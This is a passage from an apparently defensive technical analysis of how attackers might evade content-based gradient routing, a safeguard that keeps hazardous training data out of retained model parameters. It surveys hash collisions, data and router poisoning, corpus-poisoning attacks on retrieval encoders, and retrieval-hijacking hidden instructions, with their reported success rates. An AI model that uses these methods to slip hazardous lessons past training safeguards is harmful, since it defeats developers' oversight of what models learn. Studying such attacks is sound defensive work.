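Two embeddings form some angle θ at the origin. A random hyperplane crosses the plane containing them in a line with a random direction. This line separates the embeddings only if it passes through the angle between them, which happens with probability θ/π. The embeddings therefore agree on any one bit with probability 1 − θ/π, and on all K bits with probability (1 − θ/π)^K.

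| Angle between embeddings | Same bit | Same 8 bits | Same 16 bits | Same 96 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 97% | 80% | 64% | 7% |
| 15° | 92% | 50% | 25% | 0.02% |
| 30° | 83% | 23% | 5% | below 0.001% |
| 60° | 67% | 4% | 0.2% | below 0.001% |

Two texts 60 degrees apart share most of their hash bits, but have only about a 4% chance of landing in the same 8-bit bucket. They must be within about 15 degrees of each other to have at least an even chance. In the earlier toy example, the English story with Spanish dialogue lies about 30 degrees from the benign centre and 60 degrees from the hazardous one. An 8-bit hash would have about a 23% chance of placing it in the benign centre's bucket and a 4% chance of placing it in the hazardous centre's bucket, so it would usually land in a third bucket.

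The difficulty of the attack therefore depends heavily on how the developer treats those other buckets. If the developer marks a few buckets as hazardous and treats the rest as benign, an attacker only has to move a text out of the hazardous ones, but if the developer trusts a short list of benign buckets and treats the rest as hazardous, the attacker has to move it into one on the list. Moving a text out of the hazardous buckets may also take more than one flipped bit, because if it is full of hazardous vocabulary, the buckets around its own may be hazardous too.

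The probabilities in the table apply before the developer has drawn the hyperplanes. After that, each text has one bucket, which anyone with the encoder and the hyperplanes can compute. The formula is only a rough guide for learned hash functions, because their boundaries are fitted to their training data.

### Moving an image into a chosen bucket

*Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first attack that steers an image towards the hash codes of a chosen class. Suppose an attacker wants a picture of a dog to retrieve pictures of cats. The attacker first computes an anchor code to represent cats in general, taking the majority value of each bit across the codes of several cat pictures. The codes (+, −, +, +), (+, −, −, +) and (+, +, −, +) produce the anchor (+, −, −, +). This anchor has the smallest possible total Hamming distance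 to the three codes, because each bit adds to the total separately and the majority value differs from the fewest codes.

The attack then searches for an altered image x′ that solves

minimise d_H(F(x′), h) subject to |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where d_H is the Hamming distance, h is the anchor code and ε limits the change to each pixel value, so that the picture looks much the same to a person. The sign function has no useful gradient, because it is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero. Bai and colleagues replaced it with a smooth S-shaped curve and made the curve steeper as the search went on. They could then follow the gradient with respect to the pixels, much as training follows the gradient with respect to the parameters.

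They measured success by t-MAP, a score that is high when the attacker's target class dominates the top of the search results. With ε at 0.032, the score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rose from under 4% to 64% for 16-bit codes and 82% for 64-bit codes. Random noise of the same size had no effect. When they aimed at the code of one randomly chosen picture instead of taking a vote, the score was between 44% and 66%.

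These figures depend heavily on the hash function under attack. In *DiffHash*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on a newer hashing model, with almost the same limit on pixel changes. On an image collection that both studies used, it scored 36% to 43%, compared with 82% to 89% in the original study. But their own method, which edits a compressed representation of the picture, guided by a written description of the target, scored 69% to 80% against the newer model on the same collection.

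A high t-MAP also requires less precision than placing a picture in a chosen bucket. A search ranks pictures by Hamming distance, so an altered picture succeeds if its code is close to those of the target class. A hash router requires the code to match the bucket's exactly. A picture whose code is one bit off could still bring up the attacker's chosen results, but it would be in the wrong bucket.

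Attacks on NeuralHash come closer to the routing case because they do require an exact match. Apple announced this system in 2021 to recognise known images of child sexual abuse on users' devices. Its network turns a picture into an embedding of 128 numbers, and 96 hyperplanes turn the embedding into a 96-bit code. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network and the hyperplanes from a Mac, so they knew the function fully.

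They tried two kinds of attack on 10,000 photographs. In a collision attack, the altered photograph had to take on the exact code of a different picture. Each photograph's target was the nearest code among those of 20,580 dog pictures. In an evasion attack, the code only had to change, so their "evasion" covers placement alone, not survival after ablation. One version of the evasion attack could alter the whole picture, another only its edges, and a third only a few pixels.

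| Attack | Success rate | Total change to the picture | Largest change to one value | Similarity to original | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 90.8% | 20.8 | 0.31 | 0.965 | 1,190 |
| Evasion, whole picture | 100% | 0.72 | 0.004 | 0.9999 | 5 |
| Evasion, edges only | 99.95% | 1.39 | 0.08 | 0.9996 | 150 |
| Evasion, few pixels | 98.2% | 2.91 | 0.83 | 0.999 | 3,095 |

The total change is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, treated as lists of pixel values between −1 and 1. A similarity of 1 means the pictures are identical. Entering a chosen bucket took a change about 29 times as large as leaving one, and more than 200 times as many steps. Much of the difference seems to come from the number of bits that had to flip. When Struppek and colleagues required the evasion attack to change half the bits, it still succeeded every time, but the similarity fell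 to about 0.96, close to the figure for collisions.

The evasion figures are more relevant to a router that treats unfamiliar buckets as benign, and they are close to the worst possible for such a router. The collision figures apply to a router with a list of trusted buckets. Even there, an attacker could probably choose the nearest of many benign buckets, as Struppek and colleagues chose the nearest of many dog images.

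Some alterations require no knowledge of the hash function. Mirroring a picture changed 29% of the bits in its hash code on average, and rotating it by one degree changed more than 5%. Such edits can move a picture out of its bucket, but the attacker can't control where it goes. An attacker with partial knowledge may be able to submit pictures and see their codes. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reviews earlier attacks of this type on two widely used image-matching systems, Meta's PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA, neither of which proved robust.

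### Escaping a bucket by asking questions

Theoretical work gives a partial answer to how much an attacker gains from such access. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) studies a standard method for finding near neighbours among long strings of bits. Locality-sensitive hashing is any hashing that tends to put nearby points in the same bucket, such as hashing with random hyperplanes. In the version the paper analyses, each code is a random selection of a point's bits. The system stores every point under many such codes, and a search finds a stored point if the two match on at least one code.

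The adversary knows the stored points but not which bits the codes use, and it sees only what each search returns. It starts from a stored point z with no close neighbours and looks for a query near z whose search does not return z.

1. Begin with a query q equal or close to z.
2. In a copy of q, flip more and more bits at random, always away from z, until the search stops finding z. The last bit flipped must belong to every code on which the copy still matched z just before.
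3. Flip that one bit in q itself, which removes at least one matching code.
4. Repeat until q matches z on no code at all.

Binary search speeds up the second step. In total, the adversary needs on the order of log(cr) · log(1/δ) searches. Here r is the distance that counts as near, cr is the larger distance up to which the system may return a point, and δ is the probability that the system misses a near point on an ordinary query. An attacker who guesses at random needs about 1/δ searches. If δ is one in a million, random guessing takes about a million searches, while the adaptive adversary needs on the order of 20 · log(cr).

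A router that gives each text a single code would be easier to escape than this system, because flipping one relevant bit is enough. But the proof doesn't show that an attacker can choose a destination, and it assumes an isolated starting point. On most of the datasets that Kapralov and colleagues tried, including the real ones, the adversary reliably escaped only at distances well beyond r. Their adversary also flips input bits one by one, while a writer can change an embedding only by changing the words. The adversary needs feedback too, which an outsider can't get from a router that runs only inside a training pipeline. The result applies best to an insider who can submit texts but cannot inspect the router, and to the question of whether a secret, random hash function would be an adequate defence.

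### Poisoning the router itself

All these attacks edit an example so that the router places it in the chosen bucket, which usually conflicts with preserving what the example teaches. An attacker who can influence the router's training data might avoid this conflict by changing how the router assigns examples instead. A hazardous text could then enter the corpus with little or no editing and still land in a benign bucket.

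In the first attacks of this kind, a trigger in the input changes the input's hash code. *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses a small patch in the corner of a picture as the trigger and "yurt" as one of the target classes. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, so someone who checks a poisoned picture of a yurt finds it labelled as a yurt. This makes the attack harder, because the network can learn to recognise yurts from their shape and ignore the patch.

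Gao and colleagues solved this by adding faint perturbations that push the yurt pictures' codes away from their original values and from each other. This scrambled the usual features, so the patch became the most reliable feature the poisoned pictures shared, and the network learned to associate it with the class. They poisoned 60 pictures out of about 10,000. For 48-bit codes, t-MAP on three image collections reached 75%, 91% and 64%, compared with 19% to 26% without poison. Ordinary searches worked as well as before, to within one percentage point on average, so a developer who tested only those would have noticed nothing. The attacker had to know the hashing network's architecture.

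*BadHash* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the visible patch with a nearly invisible change that differs slightly from picture to picture. A trained generator makes the change, which moves each picture's code towards the centre of a chosen class. With less than 1% of the training data poisoned, t-MAP for 64-bit codes averaged 86% to 89% on ImageNet and 55% to 81% on a collection of pictures with several labels each. Results for individual combinations of network and target class ranged from 22% to 98%. The poison often still worked when the attacker prepared it on a different family of networks from the one the victim trained.

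BadHash also had to meet a stricter requirement than an attack on a router would, because a poisoned picture must land well inside the target class or the top search results will include other things. A text only has to cross the boundary for its routing to change.

The attack closest to what an evader would want needs no trigger. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, poisoned a hash function so that one particular unaltered picture would bring up results from the wrong class. They call the method PADHASH. If the attacker could relabel the chosen picture, training would pull its code towards the wrong class with some gradient G_v. The attacker cannot relabel it, and so takes correctly labelled pictures of the wrong class and alters them slightly until their average training gradient G_p resembles G_v. The alterations minimise

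(1 − α) · (1 − cos(G_v, G_p)) + α · ‖G_v − G_p‖ / (‖G_v‖ · ‖G_p‖)

where the first term compares the directions of the two gradients, the second compares the gradients themselves, including their lengths, and α sets the balance. Training on the altered pictures then has nearly the same effect as training on the relabelled one.

The attacker computes these gradients on a substitute model, trained on pictures obtained by querying the victim's search system. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if more than 30% of the top 40 results came from the wrong class. With a substitute trained on a tenth of the victim's data, 65 poisoned pictures in a training set of about 130,000 were enough for success rates of 78% and 83% on two types of hash function. On a set of smaller pictures with only ten classes, the rates were 39% and 55%. BadHash succeeded in only 1% and 20% of cases at the lower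 of these poison rates, 0.05%, and became comparable at ten times that amount. (Li and colleagues also count BadHash as an attack that alters labels, although its inventors describe it as clean-label.)

Those results assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. To test an attacker who doesn't, Li and colleagues prepared the poison on four architectures together. The attack succeeded 22% to 88% of the time when the victim's architecture was among the four, but only 16% to 36% of the time when it was not. An attacker who has to guess therefore fails most of the time, though a developer would be unlikely to accept a router that such an attacker could corrupt one time in five.

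Whether anyone could poison a text router this way depends on where its parts come from. The poisoned hash functions learned from labelled collections of modest size, and a developer who trains a hash function on labelled hazardous and benign text would be in a similar position. A developer who downloads a finished encoder is exposed to a different attack. *DarkHash* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) added a backdoor to finished hashing models by retraining only their later layers on unrelated pictures, without access to the original training data. Across 120 settings, the average t-MAP was above 80%. In the paper's scenario, the attacker uploads the altered model to a public platform, where victims mistake it for a sound one. The attack works only if the developer uses the altered copy, and a careful developer can check for that.

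If the router uses clusters, the attacker can try to move the cluster boundaries. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, proved that altering one data point can make unaltered points change clusters. In k-means, each cluster's centre is the average of its points. When an attacker moves a point x out of a cluster with n points and centre c, the centre shifts away from x by (x − c)/(n − 1). Points near the boundary on that side may then be closer to the neighbouring centre. The effect appeared on several small datasets, including handwritten digits and measurements of wheat seeds, and the moved point did not stand out as an outlier.

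The division by n − 1 makes this a poor attack on a large corpus. Pouransari and colleagues grouped 3.2 billion documents into 65,536 clusters, or about 49,000 per cluster. Adding 250 poisoned documents at a single spot would move the centre of an average cluster 0.5% of the way to that spot, which could affect only texts already very close to the boundary. A sample of about 384,000 of those 3.2 billion documents, as small as c-BTM's, would contain on average 0.03 of the attacker's 250.

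Most research on poisoned clustering also has a different aim, which is to disrupt the clusters generally. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2018) defines poisoning as an attempt to make the overall clustering as bad as possible. *Sonic* (2024) assumes an attacker who controls some of the data, knows the algorithm and wants it to produce wrong groupings. Such disruption would probably be obvious to a developer and would not put any particular text where the attacker wants it.

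### From images to text

The attacks on altered pictures work because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can follow the gradient in hundreds of small steps until the last bit flips. In text, replacing a word makes the embedding jump, and most replacements that the gradient suggests would be nonsense. This makes fine control harder but doesn't rule it out, since Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, forced unrelated text prompts to match in caches that compare embeddings, with a hit rate of 86%.

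In another respect, the writer of a text has more freedom. An altered image must look like the original, so the attacks change each pixel by at most ε. A poisoned document has no original to be compared with, so the attacker can choose its topic, style, length and surrounding material, as long as a model can still learn the hazardous content from it. An attack on a router is therefore limited by how much hazardous content is lost, which has no simple measure like ε.

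The developer has an advantage in timing. An attacker of a search system can adjust a picture until it works, but a poisoned document may go online months before the developer trains the router or even chooses an encoder. Unless the attacker has a good copy of the eventual router, the document has to lie well inside a benign region to allow for differences between the copy and the router. The collision attack on NeuralHash can allow for such differences by requiring each number to clear its threshold by a margin, although Struppek and colleagues set the margin to zero in their experiments.

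The largest gap in the analogy is that an altered picture only had to mislead a search. A picture of a dog with the hash code of a cat still looks like a dog to a person, but nobody in these studies checked what another model would learn from it. Gao and colleagues' clean-label attack gives some reason to doubt that the model would learn the usual features of a dog, since the attack worked because its perturbations stopped the network from learning the usual features of a yurt. But the attacker designed those perturbations to disrupt the same kind of network that later trained on the pictures. A router's encoder and the language model are separate networks, so an attacker needs edits that greatly change the encoder's output but barely change what the language model learns. Experiments with a single network cannot show how common such edits are.

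## Placing a text in a chosen bucket: evidence from dense retrieval

Researchers have mostly attacked text encoders as parts of search engines. In dense retrieval, a search engine embeds the query and ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. A content-based router uses the same kind of encoder, sometimes the same one, so these attacks show how far a writer can move a text's embedding by choosing its words. Nobody trained a language model on the resulting texts, so the results are evidence only about which bucket a text would land in.

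### Aiming at a point in embedding space

In a corpus poisoning attack, someone adds a few passages to the collection that a search engine covers, so that they appear near the top for many queries. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, introduced this attack on dense retrieval. The attacker has a sample Q of queries and looks for a passage a that maximises

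(1/|Q|) · Σ_q ⟨e(q), e(a)⟩

where ⟨u, v⟩ is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when two embeddings point in similar directions, and it grows with their length. The attack replaces tokens in a starting text and uses the encoder's gradient to predict which replacements will raise the score.

The average above equals ⟨ē, e(a)⟩, where ē is the average of the queries' embeddings. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) used this shortcut to cut the time for making one passage from four hours to 15 minutes, with similar success. The identity also matters for routing because it means the attacker is aiming at a single point in embedding space, and the centre of a bucket is also a single point.

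Zhong and colleagues tested five encoders on about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, using poisoned passages of 50 tokens each. The attacker had not seen the test questions. An attack counted as successful on a question if at least one poisoned passage appeared in the top 20 results. The table gives the original success rates in per cent, followed by those that Li and colleagues got when they ran the same code.

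| Encoder | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 / 80.1 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms (trained further on search data) | 0.5 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 84.0 | 80.9 / 96.0 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 7.0 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 7.0 | 28.3 / 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 14.3 | 34.3 / 34.5 |

Zhong and colleagues used 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, to mislead every encoder on at least half of the questions. The passages are strings of unrelated words that no reader would mistake for normal text. Li and colleagues' results differ most from the original paper's on Contriever-ms, where they suspect the paper has a typing error.

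Li and colleagues also tried the attack without any queries, which is closer to an attack on a router. They grouped the documents of two small collections into clusters and aimed each poisoned passage at the average embedding of one cluster. Poisoned passages amounting to 0.01% of each collection (about one passage in one and six in the other) reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries with both versions of Contriever. The attack had almost no effect on the two DPR encoders or the newer Dragon+.

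Much of Contriever's weakness seems to come from the length of its embeddings. The search engines in these experiments ranked passages by dot product, so a passage with a very long embedding can score highly for almost any query. In one collection, the embeddings of poisoned passages averaged 8.5 in length, compared with 1.7 for normal ones. A router that picks the nearest centre does not share this weakness, because stretching an embedding never moves it across the boundary between two equally long centres. The Contriever results therefore exaggerate the danger to a router, and encoders that compare texts by angle alone give better evidence.

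### Keeping a message intact

A passage made entirely of optimised tokens contains none of the content an evader wants the model to learn, so the evader has to keep some text fixed and adjust only the text around it. Zhong and colleagues tested this on Contriever by fixing a one-sentence conspiracy theory at the start of each passage. The attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

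A stronger method largely removed this handicap. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, used the same kind of target point but searched for the added tokens more thoroughly. They inserted passages, each a fixed message followed by 100 optimised tokens, into a collection of 8.8 million web passages. They tested nine popular encoders and later three newer ones, two of them built from large language models.

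The table shows seven of the encoders that compare texts by the cosine between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two middle columns come from a test in which each passage was aimed at one known query and had an unrelated toxic statement as its fixed message. The last column comes from a test in which ten passages were aimed at a concept, such as Harry Potter or mortgages. It gives the share of unseen queries about that concept that had at least one of those passages in the top ten results.

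| Encoder | Cosine with query, message alone | Cosine with query, added tokens included | Success across a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 70% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 0.97 | 38% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 45% |
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 0.96 | 27% |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 0.37 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Qwen3-Embedding (language model) | 0.13 | 0.94 | 43% |
| Stella (language model) | 0.20 | 0.92 | 20% |

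In the single-query test, the passage reached the top ten every time with all twelve encoders. With MiniLM, the added tokens reduced the angle between the message and query embeddings from almost 90 degrees to about 13. At that angle, the two would share an 8-bit random-hyperplane code slightly more than half the time. E5's embeddings lie in a narrow range of directions, so even random pairs of texts look similar, and its high starting value does not mean that the toxic statements resembled the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that encoders with this property tended to be easier to attack.

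These results show that a writer can keep a message word for word and still choose where the passage falls in embedding space. But the message is short (about 20 words in one case), so the added tokens make up most of the passage. A longer hazardous text would probably affect the embedding more and need more added material to offset it, leaving a smaller share of the document for what the model is meant to learn.

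The attacker needs only the ability to embed drafts with the encoder, not access to its weights. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden instructions that hijack an AI system when it retrieves the document containing them. Without optimisation, such documents never appeared in the results for natural queries. Adding an optimised prefix of as few as ten tokens brought them into the top results almost every time, across 11 collections and eight encoders. With OpenAI's encoders, the attack cost as little as $0.21 per target query. If steering a document into a bucket cost the same, 10,000 documents would cost about $2,100, which would hardly deter an attacker who knew which commercial encoder the router used.

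*TROPT* (2026), which presents a general toolkit for optimising text, also reports attacks that succeed without access to the encoder's weights. Ten poisoned passages had success rates of 72% to 76% on E5 and on an OpenAI encoder available only through the company's servers.

### Same place, different words

An attacker could also look for a different text that has the same embedding as a harmless one, instead of adding text around a message. In 2020, Song, Rush and Shmatikov showed that such pairs exist, at least approximately, by constructing texts with unrelated meanings that models scored as similar. They called these texts adversarial semantic collisions.

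In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) tested an extreme version of the idea, using 256-character strings made mostly of punctuation and word fragments. The method changes one character at a time, keeps a change if it raises the encoder's similarity score, and rejects any string that contains a query word of three or more letters. Gupta tested five encoders on seven collections and compared each string with the passage that the encoder scored highest among those known to answer the query. The strings scored higher on average in 32 of the 35 encoder-collection combinations. With the smallest Qwen3 encoder, they scored higher on 42% to 95% of queries, depending on the collection.

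Closeness to a benign centre is therefore poor evidence that a text is about anything benign. However, an evader needs a text that contains a particular lesson, and Gupta's strings contain none.

The nearest published match to an attack that keeps the bucket and changes the text is by Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*. They start from a real document and minimise

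D − min(C, λ)

where D is the squared distance between the original embedding and the altered one, and C is large when the new tokens differ from the old ones. The cap λ stops the attack from pursuing different words at any cost. A separate network turns the altered embedding back into text. Unlike the attacks on chosen queries, this one needs nothing but the document to be imitated.

The team attacked the SimLM encoder on six collections. For up to 100 queries in each, they took the top result, made one altered version of it and added that to the collection. The altered document reached the top ten for 32% to 50% of the queries and the top 50 for 51% to 79%. Documents made with the older token-replacement method reached the top ten more often, for 45% to 77% of the queries, but were much less like normal text. Their average perplexity ranged from about 6,000 to 59,000, compared with 159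 to 522 for the new method.

The new documents shared few phrases with the originals, scoring 0.05 to 0.10 on a standard measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. A language model compared each pair and judged that 75% to 92% of them did not express the same information. However, the new text is useless to a reader by design, because the formula rewards the attack only for moving away from the original words, not for moving towards a chosen meaning. Many different texts evidently share a small region of embedding space, but it is unknown how often one of them is a usable lesson on a hazardous subject.

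### Newer encoders and unknown ones

Encoders built from large language models resist the older attack better. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, attacked six of them and two older encoders, using 50 passages optimised for each. On three collections, the attack placed a passage in the top 20 for 89% to 99% of unseen queries with Contriever. The rate for the six newer encoders ranged from zero to 44%, and it was zero on all three collections for GTE. The rate for Qwen3 never exceeded 11%, and its larger versions tended to be more robust.

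These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. They come from attacks that targeted broad sets of queries with an efficient version of Zhong and colleagues' method, which Ben-Tov and Sharif outperformed by a wide margin on older encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif reached 43% on the smallest Qwen3 encoder with a stronger method and a narrower target. If a router has thousands of buckets, each one is also a fairly narrow target.

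All these attackers had access to the encoder they attacked. Passages optimised against one encoder usually fail against another. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between closely related encoders and no successes between families. In the 2025 reproduction, most rates were 0.0%. In their 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues tested every pairing of eight encoders and found no success rate as high as 1%. Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages sometimes worked on relatives of the original encoder, such as Arctic, which was trained from E5, but seldom on other encoders.

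*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a similar finding from a small case study, which tested poisoned documents on 156,777 pages of technical documentation from a network security company. Documents written for general security collections and optimised on a different encoder never appeared in the retrieval results. After optimisation on the right encoder, they ranked first or second in all three scenarios. The comparison changed both the encoder and the style of the target collection, so it cannot separate their effects.

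Fluent text on the right subject behaves differently. In *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to rewrite relevant passages with false facts. The training rewarded text that SimLM ranked highly and that contradicted the original, and penalised copying the query. The resulting documents also ranked well in systems not used in the training, including a commercial encoder from Cohere. Success was nearly perfect by a lenient measure, which only requires a poisoned document to outrank the lowest-placed relevant one. Huang and colleagues suggest that different ranking systems rely on shared signals of relevance.

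The VerTox documents are about the subject of the query, so an encoder is right to place them with it, which is probably why they transfer to other encoders. A secret encoder would therefore stop most optimised gibberish, but an attacker without precise knowledge of the encoder could still write ordinary prose about a benign subject and include the hazardous lesson as a minor part. The attack's success would depend on how much of the lesson fits in before the document stops looking benign.

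Texts optimised for both position and fluency fall between these extremes. Ben-Tov and Sharif made their added text more natural by penalising high perplexity, and kept most of the attack's success on E5. The result reads like rambling web copy about sandwiches or mortgages, which is easier to overlook than random words. They did not design these passages to work on other encoders.

### Outranking rivals and crossing a boundary

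Retrieval attacks and routing attacks both move embeddings, but they count success differently. In a collection of N passages, a poisoned passage a reaches the top k for a query q only if

⟨e(a), e(q)⟩ > the k-th highest score among the N other passages

and the attacker usually wants this to hold for many queries at once. A router with one benign centre b and one hazardous centre h sends a text x to the benign bucket if

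‖e(x) − b‖ < ‖e(x) − h‖

For centres of equal length, this is the same as ⟨e(x), b⟩ > ⟨e(x), h⟩. Only this one comparison has to hold, and once the centres are fixed, the other documents in the corpus don't affect it. With more than two buckets, the nearest centre has to be a benign one, but the attacker can target whichever benign centre is easiest to reach.

A calculation by Ben-Tov and Sharif shows how far apart the two standards can be. They grouped a wide variety of queries into 100 clusters and worked out how well their attack would do if it could place a passage at the exact centre of each. With E5, these ideal passages would reach the top ten for 47% of unseen queries, but with MiniLM for only 1.3% and with aMPNet for 1.1%. Real optimised passages reached the top ten for 9.5%, 0.9% and 0.5% respectively.

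Those last two figures mean that the attack almost completely fails against a search engine, but a text at the exact centre of a benign bucket would be the best possible result for someone attacking a router. A low success rate in retrieval can therefore coincide with full control over which bucket the text lands in. The same caution applies to the failed transfers between encoders, since a passage outside the top 20 may still lie on the benign side of a boundary. None of the studies recorded which side these passages fell on.

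By this measure routing is the easier target, but the router's attacker has a constraint that most search attackers do not. A search attack works if a reader sees the passage, and one sentence amid gibberish may be enough to mislead them. The router's attacker needs a language model to learn from the document, and most of the training on such a text goes toward predicting the gibberish. The attacker may also have to place thousands of documents without any feedback from the router.

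### Documents that mix two subjects

The toy example with Spanish as the hazardous knowledge shows how much of a lesson a benign-looking document can hold. The benign centre is again (1, 0) and the hazardous centre (0, 1). Suppose that an English passage has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a Spanish passage has (0.1, 0.9), and a document's embedding is the average of those of its passages. If a share s of the passages is Spanish, the document lies at

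(1 − s) · (0.9, 0.1) + s · (0.1, 0.9) = (0.9 − 0.8s, 0.1 + 0.8s)

The document falls in the benign bucket as long as the first number is larger than the second, which means s < 0.5. If four of a document's ten passages are in Spanish, all ten therefore update the retained parameters.

The attacker can raise this limit by making the lesson itself look less hazardous. Call the first number minus the second the margin. English passages have a margin of +0.8. If hazardous passages have a margin of −m, the document stays in the benign bucket as long as

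s < 0.8 / (0.8 + m)

For plain Spanish, m is 0.8 and the limit is 50%. For a Spanish lesson with explanations in English, at (0.4, 0.6), m is only 0.2 and the limit rises to 80%. Each passage of the lesson would be classified as hazardous by itself, but such passages can make up to 80% of a document that passes if the rest is English.

Routing each passage separately closes this gap. The encoder embeds each passage by itself, and the training program applies a different mask to the gradient from each passage's tokens. The model can still use the earlier passages as context. The table compares the two methods for ten-passage documents.

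| Document | Embedding of the whole | Hazardous passages that update the retained parameters, whole-document routing | The same, passage routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Spanish, 6 English | (0.58, 0.42) | 4 | 0 |
| 6 Spanish, 4 English | (0.42, 0.58) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 Spanish lessons explained in English, 4 English | (0.60, 0.40) | 6 | 0 |
| 10 passages, each 40% Spanish | (0.58, 0.42) | 10 | 10 |

Passage routing also helps with the second document, because it keeps the four English passages out of the removable parameters. Whole-document routing would send them there along with the Spanish text.

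In the last document, the attacker has spread the Spanish evenly, so every passage has the same embedding as the whole and routing by passage makes no difference. The developer could route single sentences, but the attacker could again mix more finely, and shorter text gives the encoder less information. An innocent sentence in a virology lesson might look hazardous only in context, or a hazardous one might look harmless without it. How finely an attacker can mix depends on the subject. A Spanish word can go into almost any English sentence, but a long technical explanation may be hard to break up without making it incoherent.

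Real encoders only approximately average the passages in a text. According to a 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, older encoders typically use the average of their token embeddings or the embedding of one special token, while those built from language models typically use the last token's embedding or an average. In each case, a token's embedding depends on the text around it, so the order of the passages may matter, and a passage may count for more or less than its share.

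A cruder problem is the encoder's limit on input length. Chang and colleagues note that one version of Contriever accepts at most 512 tokens. If a developer embeds only the text within the limit but routes the whole document by the result, a benign-looking opening is enough to send the unexamined remainder to the retained parameters. Splitting the document into passages solves this if the router embeds every passage.

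Optimised passages can still be retrieved when the attacker does not control where documents are split. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted ten of their MiniLM passages at random positions in the first Harry Potter book, then used a chat application that searches a user's documents. The application split all seven books by its own rules, often joining a poisoned passage to part of the story. For 65% of 20 questions about Harry Potter, at least one of the three pieces it retrieved contained the planted message. Without the optimised tokens, the same message was retrieved for 5% of the questions.

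## Whether a benign-looking example can teach something hazardous

An embedding reflects what a text is about, while the third condition, teaching, depends on what a language model learns from the text. The two are usually closely related (models learn Spanish mainly from Spanish text, for example), and content-based routing relies on this. But the encoder was trained to measure similarity of meaning, independently of the model whose updates it would direct.

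### How training on one text affects another task

Suppose the target task is predicting Spanish text. Call its loss L_T and the gradient of that loss g_T. Training on some text x changes the parameters by −η · g(x). If the step is small, the target loss changes by approximately

change in L_T ≈ −η · ⟨g_T, g(x)⟩

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on x also improves the model's Spanish, whatever x is about. If they are at right angles, x has almost no effect on the task, and if they point in opposite directions, x makes the model worse at it. (Developers can compute such products too, which makes them a possible basis for screening.)

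In a routed model, the mask replaces g(x) with m_b ⊙ g(x). An evader also needs the ability to remain after ablation, so the relevant loss is the ablated model's. For a text in a benign bucket, only the retained parameters then contribute to the product, and τ(x) denotes this restricted product.

A router could guarantee that benign-looking texts teach nothing hazardous if nearby embeddings always came with similar values of τ. There would have to be a modest constant K such that

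|τ(x) − τ(y)| ≤ K · ‖e(x) − e(y)‖

for any two texts x and y in the bucket. A text close to a harmless one could then teach only slightly more than the harmless one does. But if two texts have the same embedding and different values of τ, no K satisfies the inequality, because its right-hand side is zero. The encoder that Pouransari and colleagues used reduces every text to 384 numbers, whereas a gradient has one number per parameter. Texts with almost identical embeddings can therefore have very different gradients.

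We can illustrate this with the earlier toy model. Its Spanish story had the gradient (0.5, 0.3) in the two retained parameters, which we can use as g_T. The learning rate is again 0.1.

| Document | Embedding | Gradient in the retained parameters | Product with g_T | Change in Spanish loss if the text updates these parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English story about a lost dog | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.14 | −0.014 |
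| The same story with a short Spanish menu in it | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.38 | −0.038 |
| English article on the history of Spain | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.3, −0.5) | 0 | 0 |

The two stories have the same embedding because the encoder ignores the menu, but the one with the menu teaches almost three times as much Spanish. The history article goes into the hazardous bucket although it would teach no Spanish. These numbers are invented, so they show only that the geometry allows such cases, not how common they are among real texts.

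The formula is also of limited use to an attacker. It describes only one small step, and both gradients change as the model learns, so a text that teaches well at one stage of training may teach little at another. Most language models train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales each entry of the gradient according to its recent history, so the actual step points in a somewhat different direction from the one in the formula. An attacker who publishes a document months before training starts won't know the gradients or the rescaling exactly.

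### Pictures that look like one thing and train as another

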